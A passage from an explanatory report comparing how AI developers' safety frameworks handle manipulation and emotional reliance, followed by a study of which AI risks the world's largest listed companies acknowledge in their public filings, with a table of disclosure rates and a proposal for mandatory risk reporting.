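Google DeepMind made the opposite decision in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already covered cyberattacks. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the expected result. The two companies' decisions came within five months of each other and concerned much the same ability. No discovery in between obviously explains the difference, and the companies seem to disagree partly about what such a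 framework is for.

Anthropic had given a third answer in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but said nobody yet understood the ability well enough for the company to make commitments about it. That is an honest reason to wait, but it means the harms that are hardest to study are addressed last, however large they are.

Companies can also respond to dependence outside these frameworks. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people. The tests can show whether a model encourages attachment in a conversation, but not whether its users can still manage without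 it five years later.

Such tests may miss some of the risks that worried the Delphi panel most. A model could pass every test for hacking and manipulation and still help a few companies take over most of the economy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that guardrails on AI models may not be enough to deal with problems caused by competition, the replacement of human labour or market concentration, and suggests adding competition policy and labour protections.

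### What large companies admit

Companies outside the AI industry will decide much of what happens to jobs, infrastructure and everyday judgment, because they choose where to use AI. Saeri and colleagues searched the annual reports and other public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies to find out which dangers they acknowledge. They collected most of the documents in early 2026. An AI model classified the documents using the same 24 risks that the Delphi panel had assessed, and people checked the results.

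For eight risks related to disruption or erosion, these are the shares of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged them at least once:

| Risk | Companies |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% |
| False information | 16% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
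| Power centralisation | 0% |

Attacks get the most attention among these eight, though even more of the companies (41%) acknowledged discrimination, which doesn't need an attacker. Only 3% of the companies mentioned inequality or unemployment, so economic disruption got no more attention than loss of agency. But a quarter acknowledged that AI could devalue human creativity, a category that includes disruption of creative and knowledge-based industries. Many of these companies make their money from such work and could lose some of it themselves.

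Self-interest probably explains much of the pattern. When companies can choose what to report, they tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that fall on other people. A bank loses money if criminals use AI to break into its accounts, but it may save money by replacing its clerks. A software company may benefit if its customers can no longer work without its product.

There was also no clear correlation between how severe the Delphi panel thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. The panel gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe within five years, but none of the 100 largest companies, some of which would be among the main beneficiaries of centralisation, acknowledged the risk.

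Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all, and Saeri and colleagues estimate that the same is true of 62% of the largest thousand. Among those thousand, they estimate that only about four acknowledge the risk of losing human agency, while about 160 acknowledge the risk of weapons and cyberattacks. However, a company may manage a risk without writing about it, and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed on a stock exchange when the researchers chose the companies.

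They propose requiring every large company to report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and on others that depend on its industry and its role in developing or using AI. That would make companies easier to compare. The proposal would work less well for harms that no single company causes. If every employer in a city replaced its trainee accountants with AI, each could truthfully report a small change in its own hiring, and none would have to report that the city had stopped training accountants.
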